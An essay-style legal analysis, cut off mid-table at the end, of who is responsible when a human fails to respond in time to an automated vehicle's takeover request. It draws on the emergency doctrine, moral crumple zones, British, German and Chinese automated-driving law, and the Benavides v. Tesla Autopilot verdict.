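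### The agony of the moment

The English version of the rule comes from a collision on the Thames in September 1878. A pleasure steamer, the Princess Alice, crossed ahead of a cargo ship, the Bywell Castle, which ran her down, killing more than 600 people. The Bywell Castle had turned at the last moment, and Crosbie (2008) notes in *Manoeuvring in the Agony of the Moment* that the turn was judged wrong at the time. The Court of Appeal still cleared the ship in 1879. The judges would not blame the Bywell Castle's crew for a poor decision made with almost no time, because the Princess Alice's mistake had put them in extreme danger.

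Later shipping cases applied the idea to slow responses as well as wrong ones. In *Moatschappij Hoek-Van-Holland v. Clyde Shipping Company* (1902), decided by Scotland's Court of Session, another ship's wrong manoeuvre put a vessel in difficulty. Its crew delayed for a moment and did not make the required signals. The missing signals created a presumption of fault, but the judges held that the evidence rebutted it. In *United States Shipping Board v. Laird Line* (1924), a House of Lords case about a collision at the edge of a fog bank, one issue was the three seconds that passed before someone on the slower ship gave the correct order. Three seconds is close to the average takeover time in driving experiments.

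The rule also matters when a court divides blame between two parties. In the Admiralty Division's *The Fagerstrand* (1929), a steamship failed to give way to a fishing vessel in broad daylight. The steamship's side argued that the fishing vessel was also negligent in how it turned just before the collision. The judge found for the fishing vessel.

The rule concerns decisions made under pressure, so it matters when the pressure ends. The Court of Appeal (1949) heard a case about a yachtsman who had caused a collision with a ferry and fallen into the water. The ferry's crew stopped its paddles but then restarted them, pulling him under and injuring him. The trial judge found for the yachtsman, and one issue on appeal was whether the danger he had created still existed when the crew restarted the paddles. A driver who takes over, stops safely and pulls out 20 seconds later without looking would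 have the same difficulty showing that the emergency was still going on.

### A taxi driver and an armed robber

American courts excuse a late or wrong response only if the emergency was sudden and unexpected, the person did not cause it, and the response was reasonable in the circumstances. New York's version of the rule, quoted in New York Appellate Digest's *Transit Authority Not Liable Under the Emergency Doctrine*, covers a situation that "leaves little or no time for thought, deliberation or consideration". It also covers people who are understandably too shaken to weigh their options.

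A New York court applied the emergency doctrine in Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Company in 1941. An armed robber, chased by his victim, got into a taxi and demanded that the driver take him away, according to Casebriefs' *Cordas v. Peerless Transp. Co*. The driver jumped out while the taxi was running, and it mounted the pavement. It injured a woman and her two young children, and she sued the driver's employer for negligence, according to Studybuddy Pro's *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co*. The court dismissed the claim.

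The robber appeared suddenly, and the driver had no reason to expect him and had done nothing to bring him there. The driver's response is harder to call reasonable, since a taxi with nobody at the wheel is obviously dangerous to people on the pavement. The court accepted that someone threatened with a gun cannot be expected to think as carefully as someone with time to deliberate.

Small changes to the facts could have changed the result. If the driver had agreed to help with the robbery, he would have helped cause the emergency. It would have been plainly unreasonable for him to leave the taxi rolling if the robber had already run off. If the driver had been a guard whose job was to carry cash and deal with armed robbers, the court might not have accepted that the robbery was unexpected. A person whose job is to take over from a machine is in a similar position to the guard.

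The doctrine does not set a separate, lower standard of care. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes influential summaries of American law called Restatements. Dog Bite Law's *Sudden Emergency Doctrine* reproduces the 1965 Restatement, under which an emergency requiring a rapid decision is "a factor" in judging whether the person's choice was reasonable. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) covers emergencies in section 9. Elsewhere it defines negligence as a failure to use reasonable care "under all the circumstances", as Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard* explains.

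A jury usually decides whether a response was reasonable. But a judge can decide it without a trial if the evidence supports only one conclusion, as New York Appellate Digest reports in its account of a taxi driver who came upon three cars that had just crashed. In the Transit Authority case, a car allegedly reversed out of a driveway at high speed to get over a snow bank and into the path of the authority's vehicle. The appeals court held that the authority was not liable to its injured passenger.

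### Why Colorado dropped the instruction

Some states have stopped telling juries about the emergency doctrine, although jurors there can still take an emergency into account. The Colorado Supreme Court gave the fullest reasons for doing so in *Bedor v. Johnson* (2013). In January 2004, Michael Johnson hit an icy patch of snow outside Telluride, spun across the road and collided with Richard Bedor's car. Johnson drove that road regularly and knew ice might form there. Witnesses disagreed about whether he had been speeding or drunk.

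The trial judge told the jury that a person who is in a sudden emergency "through no fault of his or her own" is not negligent if they act as a reasonably careful person would. The jury found for Johnson. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the evidence did not justify the instruction, and told trial judges to stop giving that instruction in all negligence cases.

The majority thought the instruction was no longer of much use. Courts had developed the doctrine when a plaintiff who was even slightly at fault could recover nothing, and it protected people who made one bad decision in a crisis. Colorado now reduces the compensation in proportion to the plaintiff's share of the fault. Judges also already tell jurors to compare the person's conduct with what a careful person would do "under the same or similar circumstances", which include emergencies.

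The instruction could also mislead a jury. It did not define a sudden emergency, and jurors might have thought the judge had already decided that there was one and that Johnson had not caused it. Giving a separate instruction could also suggest that a lower standard of care applied. Finally, the majority was concerned that the instruction drew attention to what Johnson did once he hit the ice, although his speed and drinking beforehand might have mattered more.

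Arkansas, Mississippi, Nebraska and New Mexico had already abolished the instruction, and Montana and Oregon had done so for car accidents. Courts in Alaska and Hawaii had strongly discouraged it.

Two Colorado judges dissented. Justice Eid agreed that the instruction merely repeated the ordinary standard, but saw no sign that it had misled anyone. Most of the evidence in the three-day trial concerned speeding and drinking, so the jury was unlikely to have ignored what happened before the ice. Justice Boatright relied on the court's 1991 decision, which had kept the instruction because it helped jurors apply the reasonable-person standard to an emergency. The court had considered the same objections then, and he saw nothing that had changed.

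Eid was probably right about Johnson's trial, but the majority's concern about earlier conduct applies strongly to handovers. The important decisions often come before the alarm, when someone chooses where to look, how many systems one person supervises or how early the system alerts that person. An instruction that focuses on the last three seconds could lead a jury to overlook these earlier decisions.

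### Doctrines that are easy to confuse with it

Several other rules can also protect someone who causes harm under pressure. The examples in the table are invented.

| Rule | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctrine | A driver swerves the wrong way round a fallen load | Not negligent if a reasonable person might have done the same |
| Excused breach of a safety statute | A driver crosses a solid line to avoid the load | The breach does not count as negligence |
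| Sudden incapacity | A driver faints because of an undiagnosed illness | Not negligent if the driver had no warning |
| Necessity as a justification | A driver knocks down a fence to avoid killing a child | The act was right in the circumstances |
| Duress or necessity as an excuse | A driver steers into a cyclist to save their own life | The act was wrong, but the law may not blame the driver |

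In many American states, breaking a safety statute is normally negligence in itself. New York's highest court allowed an exception in 1939, after a car hit two people walking on the side of the road the statute prohibited. They had chosen that side because traffic was much heavier on the other. The judges reasoned that the legislature had not considered such a situation and that the pair had acted in the spirit of the rule. This exception helps a driver who has to break a traffic rule during a takeover, but it does little for a driver who fails to act.

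Incapacity can excuse people who could not respond at all. In Mansfield v Weetabix, reported in 1998, a lorry driver crashed into a shop because an illness he did not know about had lowered his blood sugar. England's Court of Appeal held that he was not negligent, because he could not reasonably have known that he was unfit to drive. ICLR's *The Saint Angus* reports a similar case, a collision at sea caused by the master's sudden illness, under the heading of unavoidable accident. A fallback user who has a first, unforeseeable seizure just before a takeover request would have a good argument on these grounds, but someone who dozed off after a night without sleep would not.

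German criminal law separates justification from excuse more clearly than English or American law does. Section 34 of the German Criminal Code makes it lawful to harm one interest to protect another from immediate danger if there is no other way to avert the danger and the protected interest substantially outweighs the harmed one. Knocking down a fence to save a child is clearly lawful, for example, although the fence's owner can still claim compensation under civil law.

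A driver who steers into a cyclist cannot rely on section 34, because German law does not weigh one innocent life against another. Section 35 may still excuse the driver if they acted to save themselves, a relative or someone close to them from an immediate danger to life, limb or liberty. The act remains unlawful, but the driver is not guilty of a crime.

Section 35 does not apply to people who could be expected to accept the danger, for example because they caused it or because they have a special legal duty, as firefighters do. Like the emergency doctrine, it depends on what people did beforehand and what role they had taken on. But both German sections concern someone who chooses to do harm to prevent other harm. A supervisor who misses a takeover request while reading has made no such choice, so neither section gives them a defence for being late.

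### Is a takeover request unexpected?

None of these cases involved a takeover request, so they apply to one only by analogy. The closest American precedents concern the extent to which a driver foresaw the hazard.

In a 2011 case that the Colorado Supreme Court discussed in Bedor, a driver had put her car into four-wheel drive because she expected icy roads. The court held that the ice she hit was not unexpected. A Level 3 user is in a similar position, since the car may drive itself only on the understanding that the user will respond to a takeover request. On this reasoning, such a request can hardly be an emergency, even if it comes at a bad moment.

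But courts do not treat every foreseeable event as expected. In the 1991 Colorado case, an unidentified driver swerved into the centre lane, and the defendant braked and jerked her car to the left. The court thought the jury could treat this as a sudden emergency, even though all drivers know that others sometimes swerve. In Bedor, Eid similarly distinguished knowing that there might be ice somewhere from setting out in wintry conditions. A user who has gone months without an urgent request could say that they knew one might come eventually but had no reason to expect it when it did.

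The disagreement narrows if we separate the alarm from the hazard that triggered it. The user is supposed to expect an alarm, so the emergency doctrine offers little excuse for continuing to read after it sounds. But the hazard itself may be a surprise. Suppose the user looks up promptly, finds a mattress in the lane and a lorry alongside, and brakes so hard that the car behind hits them. The doctrine was made for this kind of quick choice between bad options.

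A person who freezes has a weaker case for being excused than one who acts. The majority in Bedor said that losing control was not a "deliberate response" to an emergency, and that earlier cases had allowed the instruction only when someone had acted deliberately. Eid objected that because people can be negligent by failing to act, a jury should also be able to find a failure to act reasonable. Her argument is more convincing, and the Scottish decision on momentary delay supports it. Boatright added that, according to an accident expert, Johnson had tried to correct his course.

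Often the user does not need the doctrine. If the alarm sounds 1 second before impact, the user is not negligent, because no ordinary person could have prevented the crash. The hard cases are those in which most people would have responded in time but the user did not.

Courts do not usually make allowances for someone who is naturally slow. Open Casebook reprints an English case from 1837 about a farmer who ignored five weeks of warnings that his haystack might catch fire. The haystack caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages, and he argued that he had used his best judgement. The court held him to the standard of a person of ordinary prudence. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 that the law makes no allowance for someone "born hasty and awkward", whose accidents are just as troublesome to the neighbours as anyone else's.

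This standard is hard to express as a number of seconds. In the worked example in the previous section, about 1 driver in 47 would need more than 7 seconds, but some of those drivers may be careful people who happened to be looking the wrong way. A jury would have to decide whether a particular driver had been careless, and evidence on takeover times could show only how unusual the delay was.

### Did the supervisor cause the emergency?

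A supervisor who had to keep watching cannot easily blame the emergency on the machine. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, by Marchant and Bazzi, describes a 1940s court decision about a plane that crashed on autopilot. The court held the pilot responsible because the pilot still had a duty to keep a "proper and constant lookout". The same argument would apply to a Level 2 driver or to the operator in Tempe, whose task was to watch the road.

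At Level 3 the argument changes because the rules let the user look away. It would be odd to let someone read and then treat the reading as the cause of the emergency. But American courts generally treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of reasonable care, not proof. A user whose noise-cancelling headphones drown out the alarm may have been careless even if no rule mentions headphones. Some countries now settle part of this question by statute.

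It is less clear whether accepting an impossible task can be negligent. Suppose an employee agrees to supervise six software agents, knowing from experience that alarms go unanswered for 15 minutes. One agent goes wrong and causes damage before the employee reaches its alarm. Even if the employee had no time to respond to that alarm, they had time earlier to refuse the job or ask for fewer agents.

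Pennsylvania cases about blind pedestrians, reprinted by Open Casebook, give some support to the claim against the employee. In 1942 the state's highest court denied compensation to a salesman with very poor sight who had fallen into a trench in the pavement while walking without a cane, a dog or a companion. The court reasoned that a person who knows of a limitation must take reasonable steps to make up for it. In a later case, a blind man fell into an open cellar while using a cane, and the same court refused to assume that he had been careless. He had to make a reasonable effort to compensate for his blindness, but not to discover everything a sighted person would.

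By analogy, people who know that they cannot keep up must act, such as by pausing some of the agents or telling their manager. If they have done what they reasonably can, the remaining risk should not count as their fault. The analogy is imperfect because a pedestrian can buy a cane, but an employee often cannot change the number of agents, the deadline or the design of the alarm. Many supervisors also don't know how often they would respond too late. A driver has even less chance to find out, and may reasonably assume that a system approved for sale gives enough warning.

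Knowledge matters even more in criminal law. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, explain that under the Model Penal Code, an influential American template, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. They are only negligent if they are unaware of a risk they should have noticed. So an operator who knows they regularly miss alarms and carries on could face a more serious charge than one who has never thought about it. Continental European systems draw a similar line between people who accept that harm may occur and those who unreasonably assume it won't.

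Giannini and Kwik argue that requiring permanent human oversight is a crude solution that conflicts with what is known about human attention and can turn the supervisor into a scapegoat. They recommend licensing and training users, and testing whether a takeover request actually allows a person to regain control. A court need not follow these proposals for reform, but the tests would also produce useful evidence. If a manufacturer's own trials showed that a third of users missed the deadline, it would be hard to argue that a user who missed it had acted unreasonably.

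According to Marchant and Bazzi, the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, considers Level 2 and 3 vehicles inherently unsafe because of the handover problem. It wants courts and legislatures to make liability for accidents truly strict, with no need to prove fault. Its members would benefit from a rule that made claims easier to win, but the research on takeover times supports its point about driver attention.

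### Can a manufacturer plead an emergency?

A manufacturer has little basis for claiming an emergency of its own, even when a hazard appears suddenly in front of the car. Its engineers chose the sensors, the alarm and the deadline months or years earlier, and they had time to test and change them.

The reason for leniency also doesn't apply to software. The emergency doctrine allows for the mistakes people make when they are frightened and have no time to think, and software does not panic. Courts can consider its physical limits, such as sensor range and stopping distance, when they decide whether the design was good enough.

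Marchant and Bazzi suggest that a manufacturer may be able to plead excuse in one rare situation, when the car deliberately hits one thing to avoid a worse crash. This is closer to necessity than to the emergency doctrine, because the manufacturer decided in advance what the car should prioritize. The outcome would probably depend on those priorities and the reasons for them. The law here is undeveloped, and Marchant and Bazzi are predicting what courts and juries would do.

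They also don't expect a manufacturer to succeed by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the situation. They imagine a car that drives through a red light because it mistakes a green balloon for a green light. The company may never have thought of balloons, but it knew that the car would sometimes meet situations it had not been prepared for. They expect a jury to make the company bear the cost.

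A claim can still fail if the hazard was unavoidable, because the plaintiff usually has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. In many American states, proving a defect involves showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the danger. If a load falls off a lorry 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 130 km/h, the car reaches it in less than 0.3 seconds. Even if the car braked instantly at 8 metres per second squared, it would slow by only about 8 km/h before impact. No alarm or deadline would have prevented that crash, although the plaintiff might argue that the car had been following too closely.

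If the load lands 150 metres ahead, the manufacturer's position is much worse. A car that detects it within 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard stops after about 136 metres. If the manufacturer had designed the car to sound an alarm and wait for the driver, the plaintiff could point to automatic braking as the better design. Marchant and Bazzi expect that, with hindsight, a plaintiff's expert will almost always find something the system could have done better. They also doubt that a good overall safety record would help, because courts have judged other vehicles by the type of crash involved.

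The driver's conduct still matters. At Level 2 or 3, the manufacturer can argue that the driver was responsible for responding. The plaintiff can reply that the driver's failure was predictable and that a better design would have allowed for it. A jury can accept part of each argument, as the Benavides jury did in 2025 when it divided the blame for a fatal Autopilot crash between Tesla and the driver.

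The emergency doctrine may indirectly protect a company that employs the supervisor. In Cordas, the injured woman sued the taxi company over its driver's actions, and the claim failed because the driver had not been negligent. A company could defend itself in the same way if its remote operator made a reasonable but wrong choice in a sudden crisis. That defence would not defeat a separate claim that the company had given one operator too many vehicles to watch, because the company had plenty of time to make that decision.

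## Who is responsible when nobody could have responded in time?

If a takeover request before a crash comes too late for anyone to respond, the user is not negligent. But that does not settle who is responsible for the crash or who should compensate the people it injured. Philosophers have written mostly about blame, while traffic and insurance law must also determine who pays.

In an invented case, a Level 3 car is driving itself at 100 km/h while its user reads, as the rules allow. A lorry carrying a large road sign has broken down in the lane. The car's sensors detect the lorry 6 seconds before impact, but its software, which learned to recognise objects from examples, misclassifies the lorry as a sign above the road. After 4 seconds the software corrects the error and issues a takeover request. The user looks up at once, but the car hits the lorry 2 seconds after the request and injures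 the lorry's driver.

The car was 56 metres from the lorry when the alarm sounded. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it would have needed 48 metres to stop. That left the user about a quarter of a second to respond, less than even the fastest group in the takeover experiments needed. The car had plenty of time, because its sensors first detected the lorry from 167 metres away.

### Blame for a two-second warning

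The user is the easiest person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) analysed several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. She introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people wrongly blame someone who had little control over what the system did. The nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, this can happen by accident or on purpose.

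In the invented case, the police would find a book on the floor and a record showing that the user did not brake. The manufacturer could truthfully say that the car had signaled for the user to take over, and the 4 lost seconds might never be discovered.

Xu Hui, a member of the standing committee of China's legislature, made a similar complaint about real cars to fellow legislators. He said that some carmakers market driver assistance as automated driving, then blame users for "not taking over in time" after a crash, according to *保護車主 中國人大修法管自駕車 明定事故責任*, a report in the Chinese-language World Journal (世界新聞網).

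An Observer column republished on the blog Memex applies Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to the operator in the Tempe crash, who faced criminal charges while Uber did not. The term fits this case only partly, because an attentive operator would probably have had time to act. Whether the nearest human is a scapegoat depends on how much control they had, and the term does not identify who deserves the blame instead.

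Perhaps nobody is responsible. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that we traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, but that this makes sense only if they can predict its behaviour. They may be unable, even in principle, to predict what a machine that learns will do. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

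Everyone in the invented case has an excuse of this kind. No engineer decided that the car should mistake a lorry for a sign, and the user had no time to correct the mistake. But the argument depends on what the engineers had to predict. They could not have foreseen this particular lorry, but they could have foreseen that the software would sometimes recognise an obstacle late, and tests could have shown roughly how often. They also decided that, when this happened, the car should alert a user who might be reading rather than brake by itself. That was an ordinary design decision, not something the software learned from examples. Matthias's argument is stronger when even the general type of failure is new.

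In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) look for responsibility earlier in the chain of events. They argue that a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant facts in its environment and to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. Tracing means that one can always trace the system's actions back to at least one person involved in its design or operation who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

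The car in the example fails the tracking condition because it did not respond to a lorry that its designers had good reason to want it to avoid. The user knew nothing about how the software recognised objects, so tracing leads to the people who had months to change the design. They either decided that the car should ask for help before braking, or approved it for sale despite knowing that it recognised objects late.

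Tracing can also fail if one team at the manufacturer knew how often the software recognised obstacles late and another knew how slowly drivers respond, but nobody put the two together. The company is then at fault for how it organised the work. Insisting on naming an individual after the crash could create another moral crumple zone, such as a junior engineer who signed a form. The two conditions are therefore more useful before a system goes on sale, when the company can still give someone the knowledge and authority to stop it.

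The same reasoning applies to software agents. Nobody at OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach in time to stop the agent, so a review should focus on the decisions people made beforehand about what the agent could access and who would monitor it.

Some crashes involve no earlier mistake, such as when a load falls off a lorry just ahead and the car hits it despite braking at once. The people who put the car on the road knew this could happen, but taking a small and reasonable risk is not wrong in itself. If a careful human driver in the same position would not be to blame, it is hard to see why anyone must be to blame when a computer was driving.

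### Paying without blame

The injured lorry driver can receive compensation even if nobody is to blame. In Germany, the keeper of a car is liable for injuries caused by its operation whether or not anyone was careless, unless the cause was force majeure, and compulsory insurance covers that liability. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

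China's trial programme requires at least 5 million yuan of special liability insurance for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, according to the business news service Yicai's report *自动驾驶首次被写入法律，车企承担激活状态下违法责任* (武, 2026).

Matthias claimed that the manufacturer or operator of an unpredictable machine could be neither morally responsible nor liable. The claim about liability is too strong, because liability without fault does not depend on predicting what the machine will do. An insurer only needs to estimate how often such machines cause harm.

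But compensation does not do everything that blame can. The lorry driver may want an explanation, and other road users need the manufacturer to correct the software. If the user's insurer pays and never recovers the money from the manufacturer, the manufacturer has less reason to change the design.

### Before, during and after the request

British, German and Chinese rules all distinguish systems that drive from systems that only assist, but they differ on when the user becomes responsible again.

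| | Britain | Germany | China (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a request | User is immune from offences arising from how the car drives | User may look away but must take over if the need is obvious | Manufacturer or importer answers for traffic violations |
| During the request | Immunity continues until the transition period ends | User must take over without delay | Manufacturer or importer still answers while the system is active |
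| After a missed deadline | User can be liable again, and the car must still deal safely with the situation | User may be at fault if the delay was their own | The chapter on automated vehicles has no rule on missed requests |
| Status in October 2026 | Passed in 2024, full implementation expected in 2027 | In force since 2017 | Before the legislature |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act calls the person in the driver's seat the "user-in-charge" while the system is driving. The Act gives this person immunity, with some exceptions, from offences arising from the way the car drives. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that the company behind the system, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the car drives. The user can become liable again once the transition period after a takeover request ends, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act*.

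In the invented case, whether the user is immune depends on the length of the transition period. If it is 10 seconds, the crash happens while the user is still immune. If it is 1 second, the immunity may already have ended, although nobody could have responded. The conditions for approving a car should prevent this. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* quotes the requirement that a car must "deal safely" with a user who fails to take over in time. The car must also give a further alert when the period ends. A car that hits a lorry 1 second after the user's time runs out does not meet the "deal safely" requirement.

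The immunity did not take effect when the Act passed in May 2024. Carrilho, writing on the website Net Zero Compare in September 2026, reports that full implementation depends on further regulations and that the government is aiming for 2027.

In Germany, a person who switches on an automated driving system is still legally the driver, even if they are reading while the car drives itself. Section 1b of the Road Traffic Act lets them turn away from the traffic as long as they stay alert enough to take over. They must retake control without delay when the system prompts them, or when they realise, or should realise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using it no longer hold.

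The section does not set a deadline in seconds. In German law, "without delay" normally means without culpable hesitation, so a user who looks up at once and still cannot prevent the crash has not broken the rule. The Act also requires that the system be able to request a takeover with enough time to spare, and two seconds would hardly be enough.

The duty to notice an obvious need to take over is harder to apply. If hail is hammering on the roof and the system works only in dry weather, the driver has to take over even if no alarm sounds. But the law allows the driver to read, and someone absorbed in a book may miss the first signs. A court would have to decide what a driver who was allowed to look away should still have noticed.

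China's legislature began considering its draft road safety law on 25 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026). The legislature published the draft for comment three days later, which 世界新聞網 wrongly reported as the law's passage. The comment period ran until 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026).

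Article 97 holds the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations that occur while the automated system is active. A company that believes the violation was unrelated to the system must prove it, according to *Draft Revision*, an unofficial English translation. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor quoted in *为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (刘, 2026), supports the change because rules based on a driver's fault make little sense when the system is driving.

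In the invented case, the system was active throughout, so the manufacturer would be responsible for any violation, such as driving too fast for the conditions. But Article 97 covers violations, not compensation for the injured lorry driver. *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving* notes that the general articles on crashes, 85 to 94, form the wider framework for liability.

The special chapter also does not mention takeover requests, so it leaves open whether a user who ignores one for 30 seconds shares responsibility. Reports differ on what a Level 3 user may do. 武 describes Level 3 as letting the driver look away, while an expert cited by 世界新聞網 says drivers must still check on the car from time to time.

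### Switching off just before impact

A rule that depends on whether the system is active can give a strange result if the system switches off just before a crash. Suppose the system in the example switches off half a second before the car hits the lorry. The user is no more able to prevent the crash, but may now count as the driver. Autopilot switched off about that late in some of the crashes NHTSA investigated.

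Under the Chinese draft, the ordinary rules apply to a car when its automated system is not active. A user could argue that the violation happened earlier, while the system was still driving, but the draft does not settle this. 武 reports that the industry is widely concerned about systems that switch off just before an accident, and that regulators will need to clarify such cases. They could do this in the detailed rules on handling violations that Article 103 requires the public security ministry to write.

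In Britain, the immunity depends on whether the person was the user-in-charge when the act that would be an offence took place. The car in the example should have slowed down several seconds before it switched off, so the user would have a good argument for keeping the immunity. The switch-off matters least in Germany, where the user is legally the driver throughout and responsibility still depends on whether they hesitated when they should have acted.

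American regulators require manufacturers to report certain crashes if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a last-second switch-off does not exempt a crash from reporting. This rule does not decide who is liable, and it would sometimes be unfair as a test of liability. A driver may choose to take over, drive normally for 20 seconds and then crash through their own mistake. A fairer liability rule would presume that the system was still responsible for a short time after it switched off, but let the manufacturer show otherwise.

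### Benavides v. Tesla

In the best-known American case, the jury could hold both the driver and the manufacturer responsible. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h), according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside. She died and he was severely injured.

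McGee settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. Tesla argued that the car was not defective and that he alone was at fault. It said he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. CBT News reports damages of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

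The first two amounts are Tesla's share of the compensation. If $42.6 million is 33 per cent of the total, the jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million. The punitive damages are added to Tesla's share, so it owed about $243 million despite bearing a third of the blame.

A jury can blame both sides because a crash can have more than one cause. If McGee had kept his eyes on the road, he could have braked. If the car had done more to keep his attention there, or had not let him use Autopilot on that road, the crash might not have happened. His mistake does not excuse Tesla's if Tesla should have expected drivers to make it. Jurors have no formula for turning these two failures into percentages, so another jury could have chosen a different split on the same evidence.

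Tesla's statements to customers also mattered, because drivers may pay less attention if they believe a car can drive itself. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's objection to the use of Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot at the trial. The site, which supported her decision, also reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence more than supported it.

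Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August 2026. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce argue that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry, according to the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

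The foundation's argument about blame is not decisive, because punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved, and a company can behave very badly even when someone else is mostly responsible for the crash. The size of the award is easier to attack. It is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation but only about 1.6 times the plaintiffs' total losses, so the outcome may depend largely on which comparison the appeals court accepts.

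The case applies only partly to late takeover requests. McGee had a duty to watch the road and could have prevented the crash by looking up sooner, whereas the user in the invented case was allowed to read and could not have prevented the crash after the alarm sounded. A jury would therefore have much less reason to assign that user a share of the blame.

### What the records have to show

Courts can apply any of these rules only if they know what happened in the last few seconds. Small differences in the records can change who is responsible, as in these invented examples.

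| What the records show | Who is probably at fault |
|---|---|
| Request 30 seconds before impact, no response, and the car never brakes | The user and the manufacturer |
| Obstacle detected 6 seconds before impact, request at 2 seconds | The manufacturer |
| Load falls 2 seconds before impact and the car brakes fully at once | Nobody in the car or at the manufacturer |
| System switches off 1 second before impact because the user brakes | Depends on when the obstacle was detected and when the request came |

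To check its deadline, a manufacturer would already need to record the times of the takeover request and the driver's first response. A court also needs to know when the sensors first picked up the hazard, which may be well before the system recognised it. Without that time, the manufacturer in the invented case could claim that the lorry had appeared without warning. The records must also show which functions were active and, if the car has a camera facing the driver, when the driver looked up.

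The reason the system switched off matters as much as when it did. A record that shows only "system off" does not show whether the user switched it off by braking to prevent the crash, or the system switched itself off and left the user to deal with a hazard it could not handle.

German law requires automated cars to store the time and place whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system requests a takeover, or a technical fault occurs. UN Regulation 157 also requires cars to record the reasons for takeover requests and switch-offs, but it requires timestamps only to the whole second. Two events logged 2 seconds apart may therefore have happened anywhere from just over 1 second to almost 3 seconds apart. A driver would not have had time to respond in 1 second, but could at least have begun to brake in 3. The log must show the order of events within the same second,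 but investigators would need more precise data to establish the time between them.

The manufacturer often controls the best evidence. In the Benavides case, the plaintiffs' lawyers accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the evidence was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*.

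Two articles of the Chinese draft address this problem. Article 98 lets the police retrieve a car's data after a crash and requires the manufacturer to cooperate. If a manufacturer claims that its system was not involved in a violation, Article 97 requires it to prove this, so missing records would hurt the manufacturer's case instead of the user's. A similar burden of proof in compensation claims would give manufacturers a strong reason to keep complete and accurate records.

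## How far can the human driver serve as a model?

People use the human driver as a model in two ways that are easy to confuse. Regulators use a good driver as a standard for the machine, requiring an automated car to be at least as safe as a careful person. Designers use the driver as a model for people who supervise machines when they assume that a supervisor needs about as long to respond as a driver does. The safety standard works fairly well for cars, although the details are disputed. Treating a supervisor like a driver is already doubtful inside a car, and more so with other kinds of system.

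### The competent and careful driver

The United Nations' published version of Regulation 157 defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than with a competent and careful person driving manually. The new global rules keep this idea. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the January draft required a system to perform "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver", and UN News describes the adopted text in similar terms.

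Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall. British courts already apply this standard in careless driving cases, where the offence is driving below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver.

China's new national standard uses a narrower description. According to *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026), a system must be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive driver who is already driving, which excludes someone who has just stopped reading a book.

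All these standards require driving that is better than average, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, but not perfect, since careful drivers sometimes crash too. None of them includes a number, so a regulator who wants to test a car against a careful driver has to specify how such a driver would react.

### A careful driver in numbers

Regulation 157 includes two simulated drivers to help distinguish crashes that a careful person could prevent from those that nobody could. The simpler one follows fixed steps when a vehicle cuts in, and can only brake.

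Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h and a vehicle in the next lane, 25 metres ahead, is travelling at 64 km/h. The gap closes by 10 metres every second. The simulated driver ignores the other vehicle's sideways movement until the vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, because vehicles normally wander that much.

| Seconds since the vehicle drifted too far | What the simulated driver does | Gap, in metres |
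|---|---|---|
| 0 | Begins to perceive a risk | 25.0 |
| 0.4 | Has recognised the risk | 21.0 |
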